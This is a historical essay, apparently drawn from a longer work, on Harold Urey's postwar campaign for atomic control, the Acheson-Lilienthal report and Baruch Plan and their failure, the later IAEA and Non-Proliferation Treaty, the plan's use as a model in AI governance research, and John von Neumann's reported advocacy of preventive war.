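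The scientists thought the public was taking the bomb too casually. They hoped that people who understood what it could do would fear it as they did and support an authority strong enough to control it. "I write this to frighten you," Urey told *Collier's* readers. "I'm a frightened man, myself." He also wrote a summing-up chapter for *One World or None*, the movement's 1946 joint book, which sold more than 100,000 copies according to Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*. According to Time's summary, he warned in the chapter that an arms race would put Americans under a military dictatorship long before any bombs fell.

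Urey expected fear to work on the Soviet side too. In *Collier's* he predicted that Soviet scientists would alarm their own leaders, and that if the two governments met with their scientific advisers, the scientists would agree almost unanimously on what to recommend. Shindell calls this naive.

The policy Urey wanted was itself coercive. In 1945 he favored a worldwide ban on making atomic weapons, according to Time, and in his speeches he called for a world government with the power to prohibit the bomb and police the world.

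### Three courses on the radio

In late June 1946 Urey joined a University of Chicago radio discussion with Edward Shils, a sociologist, and Thomas Finletter, a lawyer who became Secretary of the Air Force four years later. *The United Nations and the Bomb* (Finletter, Shils and Urey, 1946) is mainly about the Baruch Plan and a Soviet counterproposal made only days earlier.

Shils asked what the problem was, and Urey said there were three alternatives. The country could do nothing, which he thought most likely. It could "attack immediately while other people do not have atomic bombs." Or it could secure international control good enough to keep atomic weapons out of war.

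Urey dwelt longest on what would happen if governments did nothing. He expected other nations to have the bomb in five or ten years, perhaps somewhat longer. Because an attack could come at any moment without a declaration of war, Americans would have to live in a police state on permanent alert. He thought even that would not keep the peace, since some new Hitler would eventually decide he could conquer the world.

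Attack got much less time, and Urey did not come back to it. Finletter remarked that it might destroy another country along with the United States, and he doubted that Americans would stand for starting a war as long as they governed themselves. He conceded that they might do anything under the kind of state Urey was predicting, including start a "preventive" war. Shils thought panic might have the same result, with people wanting a war just to get it over with. The scientists risked causing such panic by trying to frighten people, but Shils did not make the connection.

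Urey conceded that if the United Nations tried to stop a violation of the control rules and the offending country resisted with its army, the result would be war. He did not think atomic bombs could enforce the rules, because bombing cities would unite the countries attacked against the United Nations. He said he would not try to police Chicago with sixteen-inch guns. He also thought it obvious that the Russians did not want war, and that there was a little time left to negotiate.

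Someone who wanted an attack would be unlikely to say these things, and I can find no reading of the broadcast in which he advocates one.

Urey's premises were more dangerous than his conclusion, though. He thought atomic war was nearly certain if governments did nothing, and that they probably would do nothing. Those premises can easily favor an early attack. A listener who believed his forecast and then lost faith in control was left with only the attack among Urey's alternatives.

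### "A war of world-conquest"

That summer Urey wrote for the first issue of a journal called *Air Affairs*, and newspapers quoted the article widely. On 29 August, 26 people signed a letter to him from Los Angeles, *An open letter to Dr. Urey, August 29, 1946* (Cutting, de Zirkoff and colleagues, 1946). They understood him to mean that the United States might have to fight "a war of world-conquest" to stop other nations from developing and using atomic weapons. They called this a shocking statement from a leading scientist, and hard to reconcile with Einstein's appeal that May for a new type of thinking, which Urey seemed to have endorsed. They wanted him to retract it.

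Their own letter gives some reason to doubt that he was recommending the war. On its second page, Cutting and colleagues listed his alternatives as world conquest, stockpiling atomic bombs and international control. That is nearly the same as his list on the radio, with stockpiling in place of doing nothing. They complained that he had left out a worldwide effort to teach people solidarity and brotherhood, not that he preferred conquest to the other two.

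If the phrase "world conquest" was Urey's own, it sounds more like a warning than a recommendation. He believed that other countries would eventually get the bomb on their own, so a single attack on the Soviet Union would not have been enough to keep it from everyone else. The United States would have had to hold down the rest of the world indefinitely.

So Urey probably brought up the war to make control look better. The evidence is thin, because it comes from a paraphrase by people who were angry with him, and the timing doesn't quite fit. In 1949 he recalled giving up on Soviet agreement only two months after Baruch presented his plan, in mid-August 1946. If he remembered correctly, he was losing faith in control at about the time the article came out.

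The Spectator's *The Dominating Atom* (1946) quoted Urey as saying that the only alternative to international control was "to begin preparations immediately for the third world war." The quotation refers to preparing for a war, not starting one. The editorial grouped Urey with American officials who now took atomic war for granted, and warned that such language would make people accept a third world war as inevitable.

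Urey's colleagues stood by him. On 17 November 1946 Einstein told a radio audience that few scientists had devoted themselves to the cause as wholeheartedly as Urey. When Einstein (1947) wrote to possible donors in January, Urey's name was still second on the letterhead.

### From world government to Western superiority

Early in 1947 Urey, worn out and unable to sleep, wrote to Einstein that his doctors had ordered him to avoid outside activities and that he could manage his university work "and that is about all." He asked Einstein to bring in other eminent men, such as J. Robert Oppenheimer, to share the burden.

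In July, according to Time's *Atomic Age* (1947), Urey told the committee's meeting in Princeton that the talks on atomic control had made no progress and would make none. He expected the Soviet Union to have a stockpile of bombs in eight years, or sooner if it was lucky, and believed war would be inevitable once it could make them. Russell held similar beliefs that year and concluded that the West should threaten to fight, but Urey and the committee again called for a supranational government.

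He was also arguing for something more limited, a federal union of the Atlantic democracies. He thought it would be so much stronger than the Soviet Union that the Soviets would not start a war they could not win, and the West would have no need to start one. He supported American aid to Western Europe, the stockpiling of atomic weapons and eventually the hydrogen bomb. His Chicago colleague, the physicist Leo Szilard, disagreed with him because he thought any union without Russia would lead to an arms race and war.

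Urey's plan depended on the West staying far ahead, and he soon doubted that it would. After the Soviet test, Time quoted him telling reporters, "We were never so sorry in our lives that we were so right." In October, in the Gisborne Herald's *Soviet May Catch U.S. In Bomb Race In Two Years* (1949), he predicted that Russia would probably wipe out the American lead in about two years. He blamed Congress and the public, saying their wish to protect "the Secret" had made the American program inefficient.

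Urey still supported world government, but he put it off. In a December 1949 speech, which a New Zealand newspaper reported under the headline *World Government Only Alternative to Future Wars*, he said that it could come only after countries under tyranny had democratic institutions. Until then, the West needed an overwhelming balance of power to deter a Russian attack. This was no longer coercive nonproliferation, because he did not want to use that superiority to take the bomb away from anyone. He did accept the risk of atomic war, and wrote that Americans would "accept atomic war" before they became a Soviet republic.

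### What the politicians held against him

Urey came under attack in Congress before the *Air Affairs* article made news. In 1946 scientists were fighting the May-Johnson bill, which would have kept atomic research under military control, and Urey backed a rival bill for a civilian commission. J. Parnell Thomas, the senior Republican on the House Un-American Activities Committee (HUAC), denounced him on the House floor as "one-world-minded" and blinded by his "intense ardor for a better world." President Truman signed the civilian bill on 1 August, so Thomas probably spoke before the open letter and perhaps before the article appeared.

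Thomas became chairman of HUAC the next year. In a June 1947 magazine article, quoted in the American Association of Immunologists' history *Immunology and Culture*, he complained that scientists had a weakness for signing petitions and joining organizations that were really communist fronts. When the congressman attacked the physicist Edward Condon in March 1948, Urey condemned Thomas and invited colleagues to a dinner in Condon's support (*Letter from Harold C. Urey, March 31, 1948*). That September, Urey and seven other scientists telegraphed Truman to protest HUAC's "smear" tactics, according to the newspaper report *U.S. Atom Scientists Object to Effect Of Spy Inquiry*.

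The same month, HUAC drew Urey into its investigation of Clarence Hiskey, a chemist it accused of passing atomic information to a Soviet agent, because Urey had recommended Hiskey for the Manhattan Project. A newspaper reporter told an Illinois commission on sedition that Urey should not work on atomic projects. In 1950, before Urey gave a speech in Montana, Congressman Mike Mansfield asked the FBI about his loyalty. The bureau had already investigated Urey and concluded that he belonged to several communist fronts.

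The worst of it followed the trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who were sentenced to death for conspiring to pass atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Urey read the transcript over a week of evenings and was shocked by how weak the evidence was. He did not claim that they were innocent, but in December 1952 he asked President Truman to commute the sentences, and in June 1953 he pleaded for a meeting with President Eisenhower. FBI agents interviewed his neighbors and learned that he led "a very quiet scholarly life." HUAC's report on the case cited him as a clear example of how communist organizations used people.

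The official charges that Shindell describes are about world government, civilian control, Urey's associates and the people he defended. None concerns talk of attacking anyone. This is not very surprising, since a congressman looking for communists had little reason to object to talk of bombing Russia. The only known protest against that talk came from 26 private citizens, who had no power over Urey's career.

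Urey's later hard line did not protect him either. He was calling for overwhelming Western strength months before Mansfield wrote to the FBI, but HUAC treated him as a tool of the Kremlin in its report on the Rosenbergs. Officials in London had trusted Russell's anti-communism, but Urey's earned him little trust in Washington, perhaps because he kept defending people HUAC was pursuing.

The attacks may have helped to change Urey's politics. Shindell cites the historian Jessica Wang, who argues that such attacks pushed progressive scientists toward more conservative Cold War positions. In his dissertation, *The new prophet*, Shindell names McCarthyism as the crisis that turned Urey's rhetoric away from a united world. Urey blamed Soviet behavior. The dates fit his explanation somewhat better, because he had turned to the Atlantic union by 1947 and most of the pressure on him came later. But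 Thomas had already denounced him by then, and Urey may not have fully understood why he changed his mind.

### Shells and the Moon

Shindell traces Urey's change of scientific field mainly to the war, rather than to a retreat from politics. The war had left Urey wanting nothing more to do with isotope separation, but by the end of 1946 he had found another use for isotopes. Sea creatures build their shells with oxygen from the water around them, and the colder the water, the more of the heavy isotope oxygen-18 ends up in the shell. Urey could therefore estimate the temperature of an ancient sea from the ratio of oxygen-18 to ordinary oxygen-16 in a fossil. The differences were so small that his laboratory needed two years to get its instruments working.

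In 1952 Urey's student Stanley Miller sent electric discharges through a mixture of water, methane, ammonia and hydrogen, and found amino acids, which living things use to make proteins. Urey let Miller publish the result alone the following year. Arnold, Bigeleisen and Hutchison wrote in *Harold Clayton Urey* (1995) that Urey's influence extended across chemistry, astronomy, geology and biology.

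Some of this research depended on government and military money, so the loyalty investigations evidently did not cut off his funding. He also argued that the Moon was a relic from the beginning of the solar system, and NASA insiders later said that theory was one of the main scientific motives for the American lunar program. The rocks that the Apollo astronauts brought back did not support the theory. But in the 1960s, less than a decade after HUAC had linked him to a communist conspiracy, NASA was using his theory and his Nobel Prize to lend scientific credibility to the very expensive program.

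## The Baruch Plan for a world atomic monopoly

The American offer that Urey discussed on the radio in June 1946 began as a report that five men, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, finished that March. They wanted a single international body to hold a monopoly on everything that could lead to an atomic bomb. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the offer at the United Nations, kept most of the proposed monopoly and added punishments for violations.

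### Why inspectors would not be enough

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, how to put atomic energy under international control. The committee passed the work to a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. Three other members were executives from General Electric, Monsanto and a telephone company. Oppenheimer, the only physicist on the board, had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. He taught the others how atomic energy worked and then drafted most of the report. *Political Authority or Atomic Celebrity* (Borghi, 2019) traces his inspiration to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had come to Los Alamos in 1943 hoping that states could learn to be as open with one another as scientists were. General Groves, who sat on Acheson's committee, recalled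 that around Oppenheimer "everybody genuflected."

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously concluded that a ban on bombs would fail if it relied only on countries' promises and on inspectors to check that they were kept. Much of the work of producing atomic power is the same as that of producing a bomb, so inspectors would often have to judge what a plant's owners intended. A single uranium enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors who knew as much as the engineers they were checking, and few good scientists would want the job. Foreigners questioning workers and prying into factories would also cause quarrels, and the resulting suspicion would give governments a reason to start secret programs.

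The board proposed instead to take the dangerous work away from states. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium mines. It would run the plants that enriched uranium and the reactors that made plutonium, and only it could research atomic explosives. Countries could keep what the board considered safe, such as radioactive tracers for medicine, small research reactors and some power stations.

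This would make cheating much easier to recognize. If countries could lawfully mine uranium for power, an inspector who found a mine would still have to find out where the ore went. If only the Authority could mine it, any other mine would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The board called this a danger signal. The signal depended on uranium being the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction. The board wrote that control would have been vastly more difficult if atomic energy could be obtained from clay or iron.

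The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among many countries. The board did not think that guards could stop a government from seizing those on its own soil. But other countries would have similar plants within their borders, and a government that seized them would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war.

Parts of the plan were weak. It relied on "denaturing", which meant adding another isotope to reactor fuel to make it hard to use in a bomb. According to the report itself, a country could undo this with a large effort, and other scientists quickly attacked the idea. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the plan for AI governance researchers, judge that the hope placed in denaturing was misguided and that the board could probably have known this. The report also left open whether the Authority should destroy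 the existing bombs or keep them.

It named no penalty either. After a danger signal, other nations would have time to take "appropriate action", alone or together, so the plan depended on force without discussing it.

### What Baruch added

President Truman chose Baruch, then seventy-five, largely because Congress and conservatives liked him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. A historian writing for the Global Governance Forum says Baruch objected that the report's plan offered only an early warning, and he wanted a way to enforce it. When he asked Oppenheimer for advice, Oppenheimer told him that control would need "world government in the field of atomic energy", with laws that applied to individual citizens.

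On 5 April Oppenheimer had talked with members of Baruch's team at Baruch's home. Afterwards Hancock, one of Baruch's associates, wrote in a memorandum that he doubted Americans would ever attack a violator with atomic bombs. He pointed out that everyone had known what Germany and Japan were doing before the war, and he thought the United States would not have fought even if it had known officially. He called this the crux of the issue. At a meeting in May, Acheson said the only two ways to go beyond an early warning were a treaty binding every nation to fight a violator, which would mean little, and world government, which would mean nothing.

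Baruch nevertheless called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" in his speech of 14 June, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reprints. He listed five offenses, among them possessing a bomb illegally, seizing one of the Authority's plants and running a dangerous project without a license. He left the penalties to be set in the treaty, as serious as the nations wished. Zaidi and Dafoe read this as including the possibility of an atomic attack.

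Each of the five great powers could veto any penalty in the Security Council, so Baruch demanded that no veto protect a country that broke the agreement. He said a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret, so there would be no time for a long debate.

The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place. The consultants had also allowed American production to continue at first, so this was less of a change than it may seem. Baruch did weaken their idea of ownership by letting control of each uranium deposit depend on local conditions. Borghi reports that Baruch and Byrnes both sat on the board of the Newmont Mining Corporation, which had large stakes in uranium mines. This connection does not prove a motive, and Baruch also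 had political reasons for wanting a tougher plan.

### Gromyko's answer and the vote

On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first agree never to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. They would discuss verification afterwards, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US government history. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. Since only the United States had any bombs, it alone would have had to give anything up at once. On 1 July the United States exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll, which probably made its offer look less generous.

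In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, David Holloway uses Soviet cables to trace how the Soviet position developed. In October 1946 the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, an adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that it appeared to oppose any checking at all. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and in November he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Meanwhile, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov denounced the American plan as a way to prolong the atomic monopoly.

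Baruch pressed for a decision, and on 30 December 1946 the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report containing his main points by ten votes to none. The United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands voted for it, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. In the New York Herald Tribune, Kihss (1946), *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, called this a "historic agreement" and a triumph for the American plan.

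The plan succeeded only in the commission. *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946), a telegram, recorded three objections from Gromyko. He said that the report did not place the control system within the Security Council's system, that its clause on the veto amounted to rewriting the United Nations Charter, and that it did not begin by prohibiting atomic weapons. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the Council never adopted the plan.

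### Why it failed

In public the two sides argued most about the veto. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, all thought Baruch's demand to remove it was useless, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided. Zaidi and Dafoe agree. I think the veto was probably worth more to Moscow than to Washington. In December the Soviet Union had only one ally on a commission of twelve, so it could expect to lose every vote and had good reason to defend the one rule that protected it. Even if Baruch had dropped his clause, Gromyko's other objections would have remained.

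The order of the steps was a harder problem. Baruch's plan began with a survey of the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's. Wallace complained that the Soviets' only two bargaining assets were American ignorance of their uranium and scientific progress, and that Washington wanted both revealed before deciding whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have walked away early having given up little. Gromyko's order was just as lopsided, because the United States would have had to disarm before anyone inspected the Soviet Union. A fairer timetable might not have helped much. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that Stalin would have seen any inspection thorough enough to satisfy Washington as a threat to his country's survival.

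Stalin had also decided to build a bomb. He began a crash program in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and continued it throughout the negotiations. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. This is one man's memory, and historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones, but Holloway's cables support his account. Stalin and Molotov edited their proposals carefully, but Holloway does not take this as a sign that they thought an agreement was possible or desirable. He thinks Stalin wanted to keep the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly, so it made sense to criticize the American plan while offering a reasonable alternative.

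The Americans weren't eager for a deal either. Truman lost interest by the middle of 1946, as Soviet policy toward Turkey and other countries alarmed him. Baruch and his team thought their offer was the most the United States could safely make, and preferred no agreement to a compromise. They felt able to hold out because they believed Groves's estimate that the American monopoly would last a long time, and secrecy kept others from challenging it. If Truman had believed the physicists' shorter estimates, he would have had more reason to bargain, though I doubt it would have changed Stalin's mind.

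Stalin's bomb program and American confidence in the monopoly were each enough to defeat the plan. Baruch's punishments and timetable gave Moscow good arguments for refusing, but without them it would probably have found others. Zaidi and Dafoe also conclude that better policymaking would not have saved international control. They can imagine success only in very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945, a Soviet Union content to be the junior power, or a successful American preventive strike or other coercion that stopped the Soviet program. Russell wanted to enforce the plan by threatening such coercion.

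### What happened to the scientists behind it

Oppenheimer's influence over the plan had ended before Baruch presented it. After a meeting in October 1945, Truman had called him a "cry-baby scientist" who wrung his hands over Hiroshima. Scientists had no say in Baruch's appointment and were unprepared for it. According to Lilienthal's journal, Oppenheimer predicted, largely correctly, that the Soviet Union would refuse the plan, that Americans would take the refusal as proof of Soviet warlike intentions, and that it would help those who wanted the United States on a war footing.

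The failure of the Baruch Plan did little harm to Oppenheimer's standing. In 1947 his colleagues unanimously elected him chairman of the General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists that advised the new Atomic Energy Commission, which Lilienthal headed. He also became president of the American Physical Society. He had given up on an agreement for the time being. In mid-1947 he asked Frederick Osborn, Baruch's successor, to withdraw the United States from the talks, and he concluded that the commission's main job was to "provide atomic weapons and good atomic weapons and many atomic weapons." His advice helped hold down spending on the hydrogen bomb until the Soviet test of August 1949. That October his committee advised against a crash program to build one, but Truman ordered it in January 1950. In 1954 the government took away his security clearance after a hearing that dealt mainly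 with other matters.

Scientists who campaigned for international control from outside the government had a harder time. George Kennan met some of them in August 1946 and reported that they were politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens." In 1948 the Justice Department considered prosecuting Leo Szilard for publishing an open letter to Stalin that called for control through the United Nations. Oppenheimer probably fared better because the government had asked for his plan and he was willing to work on weapons after it failed. Nobody seems to have held against him his support for a world monopoly, which had been official American policy.

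### What the Agency and the 1968 treaty kept

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an international agency that would collect uranium and other nuclear material from governments and use it for peaceful purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957. Its statute allowed it to store nuclear material and build plants, but governments gave it little to own. They preferred to sell reactors and fuel to one another directly, and the Agency became mainly an inspector and a source of technical help.

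The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave the inspectors much more to do by requiring countries that renounced nuclear weapons to let the Agency check all the nuclear material in their peaceful programs. The five countries that had exploded a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons and promised in return to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament.

| | Consultants' report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal | Agency and 1968 treaty |
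|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | World authority owns and runs them | World authority owns or manages them | States keep them | States keep them, and inspectors check |
| Existing bombs | Left open | United States gives them up once controls work | States destroy them within three months | Five states keep them for now |
| Response to cheating | Left to other nations | Swift punishment, which the treaty defines | Each state's own laws | Agency can report it to the Security Council |
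| Great-power veto | No change | None for violators | Stays | Stays |

Several ideas survived. The Agency both promotes and polices the peaceful use of atomic energy, as the consultants wanted, and its inspectors belong to an international body. The commission's report of December 1946 said that serious violations should be reported to the members of the treaty, the General Assembly and the Security Council, and the Agency's statute requires the same. Some of these similarities may be coincidental, since anyone who designs controls on uranium faces the same physics. But American officials helped to design both systems and knew the earlier one well.

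The 1968 treaty left out international ownership, so a country's having its own enrichment plant was no longer a danger signal in itself. Members have an inalienable right to peaceful nuclear energy under the treaty, and many governments take this to include enriching uranium. An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, so when Iran built one, inspectors and diplomats spent years arguing over what it was for. The consultants had rejected inspection of nationally owned plants for much the same reason. International ownership survives on a small scale. The Agency owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough for about one large reactor, which it can sell to a country whose supplier has cut it off.

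The treaty also lacks the automatic punishment that Baruch proposed. A country can leave on three months' notice, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003, and any permanent member of the Security Council can veto action against an ally. Individual governments have sometimes acted on their own. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, although Iraq belonged to the treaty and the Agency was inspecting the reactor.

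The consultants were right about the main weakness of inspection, but too pessimistic about it overall. In 1991 inspectors discovered a large secret weapons program in Iraq that they had missed for years. Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Alliances, export controls and the cost of a bomb explain much of this, but the general rush to cheat that the consultants feared under a system that depended on inspection did not happen.

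### The plan as a model for AI

Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their study to see how governments might control later technologies, including powerful AI. They found that proposals normally seen as naive can become official policy when a technology is frightening enough, although support for them may be cynical and brief. They thought AI would probably be harder to control because private companies develop it, countries already use it throughout their economies, and outsiders cannot easily check what a developer is doing. A country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can survive an attack and strike back, but Zaidi and Dafoe saw no similar limit to the advantage AI could give.

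*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the field, found that researchers tend to treat the Baruch Plan as a warning. It covers work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that rivals will not find a proposal fair if it locks in one nation's lead, which was Molotov's complaint in 1946. But it also mentions Emery-Xu and colleagues, who in 2024 revived the consultants' idea of international control. The idea is still discussed, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites both Zaidi and Dafoe's study and proposals for a "CERN for AI", an international laboratory modeled on the physics laboratory near Geneva.

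Other proposals take the later institutions as their model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses AI counterparts to the IAEA and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, alongside an American-led partnership of allies and companies. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) argues that even an agency is unrealistic because there is no political appetite for anything so elaborate. It notes that the Global Digital Compact, which United Nations members adopted in 2024, does not mention such an agency.

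A world monopoly on AI would also need an input it could control, as the Baruch Plan would have controlled uranium. Advanced computer chips come closest, because few companies can make them. But a world authority for AI would have to take over chips that businesses in many countries already depend on, whereas in 1946 hardly anyone outside the United States had an atomic industry to give up.

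## John von Neumann and preventive war

Zaidi and Dafoe thought a successful American preventive strike was one of the few things that might have kept the bomb from the Soviet Union. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly wanted one. Russell and Urey made their views public in magazines and on the radio, but von Neumann seems to have shared his only with colleagues and officials. The remark that made him notorious became public only after his death, and the American government kept giving him more work while he was alive.

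Von Neumann grew up in a wealthy Jewish family in Budapest and moved to Princeton in 1930, at twenty-six. He did important work in quantum mechanics, founded game theory (the mathematics of decisions among rivals) and designed some early electronic computers. During the Second World War he advised Los Alamos on implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates, and he sat on the committee that chose the Japanese targets.

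### One paragraph in Life

Almost all the evidence that von Neumann called for an attack comes from *Passing of a Great Mind* (Blair, 1957), an obituary that Life magazine published on 25 February 1957, seventeen days after he died. The reporter, Clay Blair, called him one of the few scientists to advocate preventive war and quoted him as saying in 1950, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Von Neumann added that if someone said five o'clock, he would ask why not one.

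Blair did not say who heard this or where, and no known letter or second witness confirms it. Von Neumann had died by the time it appeared, so he could not deny or explain it. Later authors quote Blair's wording, so they add no evidence.

Still, there are reasons to believe the gist. Blair knew the subject, having co-written a book about the hydrogen bomb in 1954, and he had evidently talked to von Neumann's widow and friends. He admired von Neumann and told the story as an example of hard-headedness, so he had no reason to invent it as a slur. The exact wording is less certain. The obituary is full of polished anecdotes, many from unnamed friends, and Blair exaggerates in places. For instance, he calls von Neumann the principal discoverer of implosion, when von Neumann had improved an idea that others already had.

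Two other lines in the obituary have much the same structure. Blair quotes von Neumann as saying, "With the Russians it is not a question of whether but when." On the hydrogen bomb, von Neumann says the question is not whether to build it but when to start calculating. He apparently had a habit of treating the decision as made and discussing only the timing. The remark about bombing also begins with "if you say", so he may have been teasing someone who already wanted a war and kept putting it off. That would make it a weaker recommendation, but Blair, who had more context than anyone has now, took it as one.

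The dates in Blair's account don't fit together well. He wrote that after the defeat of Germany and Japan, von Neumann urged the United States to build more powerful atomic weapons at once and use them before the Soviets had their own. By 1950 the Soviets had already tested an atomic bomb, so if von Neumann was still calling for an attack, he must have wanted to strike before their stockpile grew large.

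Later writers have made the remark seem more public than it was. American Heritage's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a notice of William Poundstone's book on game theory, dates Life's quotation of the remark to 1950, seven years too early. That error turns something von Neumann said in conversation into a statement to millions of readers while he was advising the Pentagon. The notice also wrongly calls the proposed war pre-emptive. Random House's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the publisher's summary of the same book, puts von Neumann and Russell together in a movement for preventive war. Blitz separates the two because only Russell offered Moscow terms.

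### When war is only a matter of time

According to Blair's brief account, von Neumann thought the world had become too small for nations to run their affairs independently, so world government was inevitable, and the sooner it came the better. But he believed it could never come while Soviet communism dominated half the globe. Russell believed almost the same thing in 1945, and Urey had also wanted a world government. They disagreed with von Neumann mainly about whether there was any point in asking the Russians first.

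Von Neumann's two remarks about the Russians fit together in a simple calculation. Attacking now is better than waiting when the harm of attacking, W, is less than qL, where L is the harm of a later war and q is the probability that it happens. Saying that war with the Russians is only a question of when sets q at 1, so the condition becomes W < L. If the later war gets worse every day, then every day of delay is a loss, and someone who accepts this reasoning has no good answer to "why not today?"

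Few people could honestly put q at 1, and the war never came. Even with q at 1, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because W also changes over time. The American stockpile was growing quickly, and the Harmon committee had doubted in 1949 that the planned atomic offensive would bring surrender by itself. A planner who was certain of war might well have preferred to wait until the bombers could win it.

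Blair's account does not connect von Neumann's remark to game theory, which people have partly blamed for it, probably because he founded the field. The remark depends only on a forecast that war is certain, and mathematicians have no special skill at forecasting war.

Von Neumann told a Senate committee that he was "violently anti-communist, and much more militaristic than the norm." He worked for the government mainly because he thought freedom would survive only if the United States triumphed over totalitarianism, whether Nazi, fascist or Soviet. Many people who knew him found his attraction to the military puzzling. His close friend, the mathematician Stanisław Ulam, suspected that he secretly admired people and organizations with power over what others thought and decided. This background makes Blair's story more plausible but doesn't prove it, since many militant anti-communists opposed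 starting a war.

### Two men who said it to the newspapers

In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, Secretary of the Navy Francis Matthews, a lawyer and businessman, said in a speech at the Boston Navy Yard that the United States should be willing to pay any price for a peaceful world, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace." The State Department disavowed the speech almost at once. Truman made clear that Matthews had not spoken for the government but kept him in his job, and the following year appointed him ambassador to Ireland.

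General Orvil Anderson, commandant of the Air War College, fared worse. His boast that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week was published soon after the Boston speech, and General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, removed him from command. On 1 September, Truman said in a radio address that Americans did not believe in preventive war, which he called a weapon of dictators.

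Anderson had been saying much the same thing for years. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) quotes the general's 1947 report on the bombing of Japan, in which he argued that an enemy who builds a force meant for America's eventual destruction has already committed an act of war, so destroying that force would be defense. In his frequent lectures on air strategy at the college, he argued that the only defense against bombers was to destroy the enemy's capacity to produce air power. Other officers made similar arguments in the Air University's journal, including one who wrote in 1947 that "the best defense is the first offense in force."

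Since Anderson's opinion had hardly changed, his punishment in 1950 must have been for how he expressed it. Secrecy alone doesn't explain why he had escaped punishment before, because anyone could have read the bombing report or the journal. The interview was different because a serving general was naming targets and offering to bomb them, in a newspaper, during a war. Gentile thinks he crossed the line by openly challenging the policy of containing the Soviet Union and terrifying the public.

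The government also had a practical reason to silence him. If Soviet leaders believed that an American attack was coming, they would have more reason to strike first. A public call for preventive war could raise the chance of the war it was meant to prevent. A private remark over lunch in Princeton carried much less of that risk.

The strategist Bernard Brodie wrote to Anderson on 2 September that the incident had put his view to the country "in a much more forceful and commanding way" than would otherwise have been possible. Brodie was probably right about the publicity, but it did not help the policy, because the president had now publicly rejected it.

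### What the policy paper ruled out

The government had settled the question in secret months before Matthews spoke. On 31 January 1950, when Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead, he also asked the State and Defense Departments to reexamine American strategy in light of the Soviet bomb. The result was the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950), a top-secret paper from that April that called for a large military build-up. *NSC 68* estimated that the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954 and considered four courses: continuing as before, withdrawing into isolation, going to war soon, and building up the West's strength.

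NSC 68 took the case for preventive war seriously. Supporters held that the Soviet Union was in effect already fighting the West, and that democracies might never mobilize properly without an actual war. NSC 68 called the second argument powerful in the light of history, but rejected preventive war for several reasons. One reason was that an atomic attack would not make the Soviet government give in, and its armies could still take most of Europe and Asia. The result would be a long war that would wreck Western Europe. The Harmon committee had reached a similar conclusion the year before.

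The drafters also thought a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans, and that being responsible for one would be "morally corrosive." People in other countries, especially in Western Europe, would be even more likely to doubt that the war was just, which would make it hard to build a satisfactory international order afterwards. Blair reported that von Neumann wanted the Soviet Union out of the way so that nations could accept a common government, but the drafters thought an unprovoked war would make nations less willing to accept any order the victor offered.

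NSC 68 rejected preventive war but allowed pre-emption. It ruled out a first strike unless the strike was clearly a response to "a blow which is on its way or about to be delivered." It added that landing the first blow was increasingly important with modern weapons, and that the United States should strike before a Soviet attack arrived if it could. Military planners could therefore go on discussing how to strike first without contradicting the president.

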